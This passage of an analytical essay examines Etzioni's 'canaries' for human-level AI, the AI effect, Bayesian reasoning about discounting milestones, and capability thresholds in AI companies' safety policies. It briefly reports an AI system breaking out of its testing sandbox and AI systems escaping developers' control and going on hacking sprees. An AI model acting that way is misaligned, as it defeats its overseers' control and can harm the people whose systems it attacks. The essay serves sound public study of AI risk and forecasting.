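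This is much like Etzioni's teenager, who notices that she parks badly and practises. But she started from her own wish, whereas Wang and colleagues told the model to discover as many different things as possible. Minecraft is also far simpler than driving on a road, and GPT-4 itself did not change as the stored code accumulated. A closer test would give an AI system no goal and check whether it noticed something it did badly, gathered examples and improved. Nobody seems to have published such a test. For now the condition is partly met, since AI can set itself intermediate problems but people still supply the overall goal.

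In this case, some people became alarmed before the achievement was complete. In CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?*, from autumn 2026, experts discussed the risks of AI "teaching itself to become smarter", which is close to what Etzioni's first canary was meant to warn of.

### Etzioni's own reactions

In October 2020 Etzioni called the canaries "trip wires". If one was tripped, it would show that AI was much closer than people had thought. Otherwise, human-level AI might be decades or even centuries away. None had been tripped yet. OpenAI had released GPT-3 a few months earlier, and he placed it in a long line of methods that had excited people too much, going back to the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems. He answered "resoundingly no" when asked whether GPT-3 understood a single sentence as richly as a ten-year-old does.

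Etzioni's first reason was that GPT-3 made huge errors, and nobody would want to rely on it to formulate foreign policy or take the SAT. His second was that it was too simple, since it only computed which word was likely to come next. The second reason closely resembles the cause Brooks suggested for the AI effect, that people stop being impressed by a thing once they know how it works. Etzioni did not treat it as decisive. He noted that a Boeing 747 flies without being much like a bird, and left open whether deep learning might be another route to intelligence.

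Etzioni's SAT example soon became outdated. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* listed the model's scores as 710 out of 800 for reading and writing and 700 for mathematics, higher than roughly 90% of human test takers. These scores meet only the first part of Etzioni's criteria for a true Turing test, which also included writing a coherent essay and making the same mistakes that people make.

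By the end of 2023, Etzioni's view of AI had changed. He told GeekWire that AI used to be narrow, and that people had to start from scratch for each new application. The new general tools had surprised him, and he credited AI systems with a "somewhat limited but very real intelligence". In the 2020 essay, the need to build each system separately had been one of his main reasons for thinking human-level AI was far off. When that changed, he acknowledged it and thought more highly of the machines, whereas the AI effect would have led him to discount them.

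Etzioni has not become an alarmist. In early 2026 he rejected the claim by Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, that a new digital species is being born. He said AI agents are "still tools", and unreliable ones. An agent might save him an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. He still writes about the present-day problems that he thought worry about superintelligence was crowding out. In *Bill Gates has the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription* (2026), he agreed with Gates that AI is displacing young workers first and eroding the tax base.

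In the autumn of 2026, Etzioni debated Max Tegmark, one of the two authors he had answered in 2020. As he recounts in *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (2026), an OpenAI system had broken out of its sandbox, a closed testing environment, that summer, and they disagreed about whether the AI had gone rogue or people had made a mistake. They agreed that companies could not be left to regulate themselves and that AI systems should have only the access their tasks require. Etzioni does not appear to have tied these controls to any canary.

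Etzioni does not seem to have discussed the canaries in public since the Stanford interview. He has neither announced that one collapsed nor changed the conditions. His remarks about reliability might suggest that he thinks they are all still alive, and his remarks about general tools might suggest the opposite, but he has not drawn either conclusion.

### Public and institutional alarm

Some people did treat the arrival of fluent, general AI as a warning. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, partly because AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks. For those who signed it, the delay in accepting the warning (D) was short. The laboratories did not pause, but the AI effect does not explain this failure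 to act on a warning. Governments did somewhat more than the laboratories. In November 2023, Britain hosted an international summit on the risks of advanced AI and set up an institute to test leading models.

A wider alarm about AI followed in September 2026. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces it largely to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the technology. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, also attributes the alarm to several episodes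 in which AI systems seemed to escape their developers' control and went on hacking sprees.

Franzen and Hiltzik both attribute the alarm to warnings from insiders and machines that misbehaved, not to a canary. The alarm is good evidence against the idea that people will explain away whatever AI does, but it is weaker evidence that they would respond to an AI doctor or a car that drives as well as they do. The two columnists also differ from the sceptics described by the AI effect. Both doubt that AI will wipe out humanity on its own and say they worry more about the people who use it, but this is a view about where the danger lies, not whether the machines are intelligent.

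## When discounting a reached canary is justified

When Davis and Morgenstern decided that the Winograd schemas had never required common sense, they did what the AI effect predicts, but they also seem to have been right that the programs of the time lacked it. Discounting is sometimes a correction rather than the bias the objection takes it to be. In those cases the canary has not failed as a warning, because there was less to warn about than people had thought.

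### Skill and where it comes from

The AI researcher François Chollet gave the best general argument for discounting in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that intelligence lies in the process that produces skill at a task, not in the skill itself. Two programs may play chess equally well even though one learned from a few dozen games and the other learned from millions or follows rules its engineers wrote. Chollet writes that developers can use unlimited prior knowledge or training data to give a system as much skill as they like, which hides how well it would cope with something new. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks nobody prepared it for.

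Suppose a company achieved human-level driving, Etzioni's second canary, by mapping every road in the world and recording billions of miles of traffic. If the method worked only for driving, this would be little evidence of progress toward human-level AI, and people would be right to discount it.

Chollet's distinction has a limit, because whether an AI is human-level depends on what it can do, however inefficiently it learned. A developer with enough money to train a machine in every skill would end up with one as capable, and as dangerous, as a machine that learned efficiently. John Etchemendy made an argument like Chollet's to Etzioni in the Stanford HAI interview. GPT-3 had processed far more words than a person encounters in a lifetime and still made laughable mistakes, which suggested to him that the approach would not lead to real understanding. Etzioni agreed that people learn from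 far less, since a child can start using a word after hearing it once. Both were right about efficiency, but within a few years GPT-3's successors could hold the conversations Etzioni had asked for. How a system learned is evidence about what else it can learn, but it doesn't justify discounting what the system can already do.

Success on Chollet's own test can also be discounted. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of abstract visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorization. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

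In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) support discounting on different grounds. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments, and they see no principled way to combine the many possible goals and environments into a single score. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things, worse at others, and prone to errors that few people would make. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, for example, but this does not show that they can handle the range of situations people handle. If they are right, Kokotajlo was too quick to infer that an AI doctor would have all but a few human abilities, because a machine might acquire a doctor's skills without the others that usually accompany them in people.

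The same argument weakens the case sceptics often make by pointing to a silly mistake. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, who fall for optical illusions. Etzioni wrote that when AI can't understand the word "it", "it's hard to believe it is poised to take over the world". Chilson and Schwitzgebel think one such gap tells us very little about a system's other abilities. They also cite the philosopher Susan Schneider's warning that anyone who expects machines to become humanlike before they become superhuman may be caught off guard. This is a problem for Etzioni because driving, medicine and conversation are all things people do, and a strange intelligence might become dangerous while still bad at one or more of them.

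### Was Etzioni fair to Go?

Etzioni excluded games because people had done most of the work, and he told Stanford HAI that AlphaGo's win was "a human victory". Taken literally, the phrase would also apply to the first machine with human-level AI, which people will presumably have built. Calling that a human victory would not make anyone safer, because who deserves credit for a success doesn't affect what the machine can do next.

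His essay contains a better version of the reason, which is that moving from one task to another took years of further human labour. This claim about how far a method extends is close to Chollet's, and anyone can check it by looking at how much work the next task takes. Etzioni's evidence was already a little out of date. In November 2019, three months before the essay, DeepMind had described MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learned Go, chess, shogi and dozens of Atari video games without being given the rules. But these were all games, so his broader point still held.

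Etzioni gave this reason only after AlphaGo had won, and we can't tell from the essay whether he would have said the same beforehand. In his favour, he said he would be satisfied by a machine that formulates its own learning problems, and he thought more highly of AI when general-purpose tools arrived. On balance, his exclusion of Go looks like a principled test, though he stated it a little too broadly.

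### What discounting costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much the method matters. Suppose someone thinks the probability that human-level AI is near is 0.1. They are watching a canary whose probability of having collapsed is 0.9 if human-level AI is near and 0.1 if it is not. A collapse is nine times as probable if human-level AI is near, and this likelihood ratio of nine measures the strength of the evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the person should multiply their odds by the ratio. Odds of 1 to 9 become 9 to 9, so a collapse raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5.

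The person then learns how the machine did it. If the method is narrow, the ratio might fall to 1.5. The odds are then 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 0.14, which is hardly more than at the start. The table gives one consistent set of figures for the rest, all of them illustrative.

| Observation | Probability if human-level AI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability that it is near |
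|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse, method unknown | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Collapse by a narrow method | 0.12 | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Collapse by a broad method | 0.78 | 0.02 | 39 | 0.81 |
| No collapse | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.012 |

Every collapse is caused by either a narrow or a broad method, so the probabilities for the two add up to those in the first row. Anyone who becomes less worried on learning that the method was narrow would therefore have to become more worried on learning that it was broad. Here the probability would rise from 0.5 to 0.81. A sceptic who examines the method but would not become more worried whatever they found is not learning from it.

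Someone who discounts every collapse, whatever the method, is using a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning that a collapse is equally probable whether or not human-level AI is near. The absence of a collapse is then also equally probable in both cases, so the probability that human-level AI is near stays at 0.1 whatever happens to the canary. This would ruin Etzioni's argument, because his ground for reassurance in 2020 was that no canary had collapsed. In the table, a living canary lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.012, but only for someone who would have treated its collapse as evidence that human-level AI is near. A person who discounts every collapse therefore can't consistently be reassured by the canaries' survival.

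The discount that was fair for Go is not justified for the dialogue canary. Language models did not learn to converse by a method that works only for conversation, since the same models also write software and answer medical questions. By Etzioni's own reasoning, this canary's collapse should therefore count for a good deal. Nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of any canary, however, and doing so would be hard because human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once.

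### Telling a correction from an excuse

An outsider cannot see whether a sceptic is responding to evidence or protecting a conclusion. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from spring 2026, borrows a criterion from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Ptolemaic astronomers, who placed the Earth at the centre, kept adding circles to account for the planets' movements but predicted nothing new. Lakatos called the first kind of research programme progressive and the second degenerating. A sceptic who discounts an achievement is closer to the progressive kind if the revised view comes with a new test that a machine could pass.

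The essay applies this to successive versions of Chollet's puzzles. The best models of 2019 scored about 5% on the first version, and OpenAI's o3 reached about 80% in late 2024. A harder version came out in early 2025, and the leading models took about a year to approach human level on it. The third version, released in March 2026, is interactive and tests exploration and goal-setting. Leading models scored below 1% on it that spring. The essay calls these revisions fair because each version specifies in advance what counts as success.

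Its author also gives an example of someone discovering a requirement they had held all along. A student in a graduate seminar had close friends known only through text. Thinking about AI companions made the student notice an unspoken assumption that they and these friends would meet if one happened to be nearby. The student had not invented this condition to exclude machines, but noticed it only once machines could do everything else those friendships involved.

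Lakatos's test improves the debate, but it does not guarantee a warning. If people respond to each passed benchmark only by building a better one, they never start taking serious precautions, even if every revision was fair. One remedy is to also treat the pace at which benchmarks are passed as evidence. The first set of puzzles lasted about five years and the second about one, and someone looking only at the latest score would miss that change.

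### Conditions that people can check

Etzioni could also answer that his canaries are mostly about performance. People who disagree about whether a machine can think may still agree about whether it drove safely across a city. How well this answer works depends on the wording of each condition.

"Human-level driving" is the most promising, because it implies a comparison for which data exist. Etzioni cited 40,000 deaths and more than a million injuries a year on American highways, but he didn't specify which drivers, roads and weather to use for the comparison. An average that includes drunk drivers is easier to beat than the record of sober, attentive drivers. If people settled these details before seeing the results, deciding whether a system had reached human level would largely be a matter of counting deaths and injuries.

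Examiners could compare an AI doctor with human doctors task by task, but they cannot list in advance the "unanticipated circumstances" that Etzioni also wanted it to handle. At best, they can prepare cases and keep them secret from the developers.

"Substantive dialogue on a rich topic" leaves the most room for dispute, since it specifies no topic, judge or human standard. Someone who believes that language models merely predict words can deny that anything they write is substantive, and the dispute is then about what understanding is. Yet of all the canaries, this one has most clearly been reached. Vague wording causes the most trouble in borderline cases, and machine dialogue is now well beyond borderline.

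The remaining canary is the exception because it is more about who does the work than how good the result is. Even so, the technical version Etzioni gave Stanford HAI consists of steps, such as labelling the data, that an auditor could check from records. His essay also requires a personal motivation, like the teenager's wish for independence, which would be much harder to verify.

Defining a canary precisely can also make it easier to game. A commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni* said that human-level accuracy on Winograd schemas would be less impressive than fooling an expert questioner, because the schemas' strict format makes them vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people aim at it. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that leading benchmarks often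 saturate within two years of release and that test questions leak into training data. They recommend keeping questions hidden and renewing them frequently. Without such protection, an exact condition encourages developers to build a system for that condition alone, which gives sceptics a good reason to discount the result.

Even a perfectly worded condition would establish only that the canary had collapsed. People could still disagree about the likelihood ratio.

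### Choosing canaries by a shared procedure

People would find it harder to dismiss a canary later if they had helped choose it and written down why it mattered. In their 2020 workshop paper *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone set out a procedure for this and credit Etzioni's essay with the idea of canaries. They published a fuller version in 2021 as *Artificial Canaries*. The procedure starts from a particular event, such as the arrival of human-level AI, and has three steps.

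1. Researchers ask experts from many fields what stands in the way of the event. They should ask each expert only about what that person knows. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods she uses every day, and a psychologist names human abilities that machines lack. The researchers then turn each limitation into a milestone, an ability that AI has yet to acquire.
2. The experts draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible or more likely. They discuss their differences and vote if they cannot agree.
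3. They look for milestones with many outgoing arrows, or for bottlenecks that block the way to an important one. These are the canaries, because reaching them should unlock much else.

In one of their two illustrations, the event is large-scale manipulation of voters. The researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns and might learn that targets leave a conversation when they realize they are talking to a bot. The researchers would then watch for improvements in language processing. So the method can warn of a specific harm without anyone deciding whether machines are intelligent.

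The other illustration concerns AI that performs at the level of an average adult on the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts, nine of them in machine learning and the others in fields from neuroscience to animal cognition, and asked them questions such as what deep learning would never be able to do. Their answers produced 34 milestones, including common sense, causal reasoning and learning from small amounts of data. The two milestones with the most outgoing arrows in the 2020 map were the ability to form abstract, symbol-like representations and flexible memory. Flexible memory is the ability to store knowledge and then retrieve and revise it in new situations, which should help a machine keep learning as its surroundings change.

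The 2021 version names a third canary, the ability to reason about things not visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions. Both versions used the same interviews, so the list evidently depends a good deal on how the map is drawn. Cremer and Whittlestone drew it themselves, without the experts, and call it far from definitive. They acknowledge that a larger and more varied group would find more relevant milestones but have more trouble agreeing on one map, and that a good map might help developers reach the milestones sooner. The method also has the "ample time" problem, since they concede that some canaries might lead to very rapid progress.

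The diagram's arrows, which run from each canary to the later milestones it should lead to, are its most useful part for countering the AI effect. Someone who wants to dismiss a reached canary has to say which arrow was wrong, and others can check this by watching whether the later milestones follow. Etzioni's list doesn't allow this check, because he never explained what each canary would make possible.

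But Cremer and Whittlestone's canaries are harder to observe than Etzioni's. Anyone can watch a car drive, whereas researchers may argue for years about whether a network has symbol-like representations. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that the ability to form these representations underpins grammar and mathematical reasoning. Language models now write grammatical prose and solve difficult mathematical problems, so either this canary was reached without clear recognition or the causal map was wrong. A workable list would probably have to use a causal map to choose the canaries and outward performance, as Etzioni does, to detect them.

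### Thresholds with a response attached

Cremer and Whittlestone propose that canaries prompt public deliberation, including assessments in which citizens take part, but like Etzioni they do not oblige anyone in particular to act. Sarma and colleagues want governments to set concrete triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest two triggers: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

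Some AI companies have gone further and tied capability thresholds to precautions in their own safety frameworks. In 2025, for example, the lower of the two AI research thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. If a model reached that threshold, Anthropic had to meet a set standard of protection against theft of the model and make a documented case that it had acceptably reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

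Anthropic has since updated its threshold for automating AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November the threshold was AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It is hard to say whether this is a higher bar than the 2025 threshold, which described what a model can do rather than how fast the field is moving. The newer threshold would probably be harder for outsiders to check, since much of the evidence is inside the company.

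Anthropic then did something close to the reverse of the AI effect by accepting the warning before it thought any current model had clearly met the threshold. On November 9, 2026, it wrote in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner notes, both statements can be true.

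This is one company's judgement of its own threshold, in a document for investors, and Anthropic has commercial reasons both to advertise rapid progress and to avoid costly precautions. Public records give some protection. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. Doing the same for thresholds lets critics check whether a threshold changed as machines approached it.

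Agreeing on a threshold in advance does not ensure that the whole response is ready. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in October that rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be supplemented by a policy on the pace of research itself. In November, the company announced that it had met a threshold for the pace of progress, but the policy's target date was still two months away.
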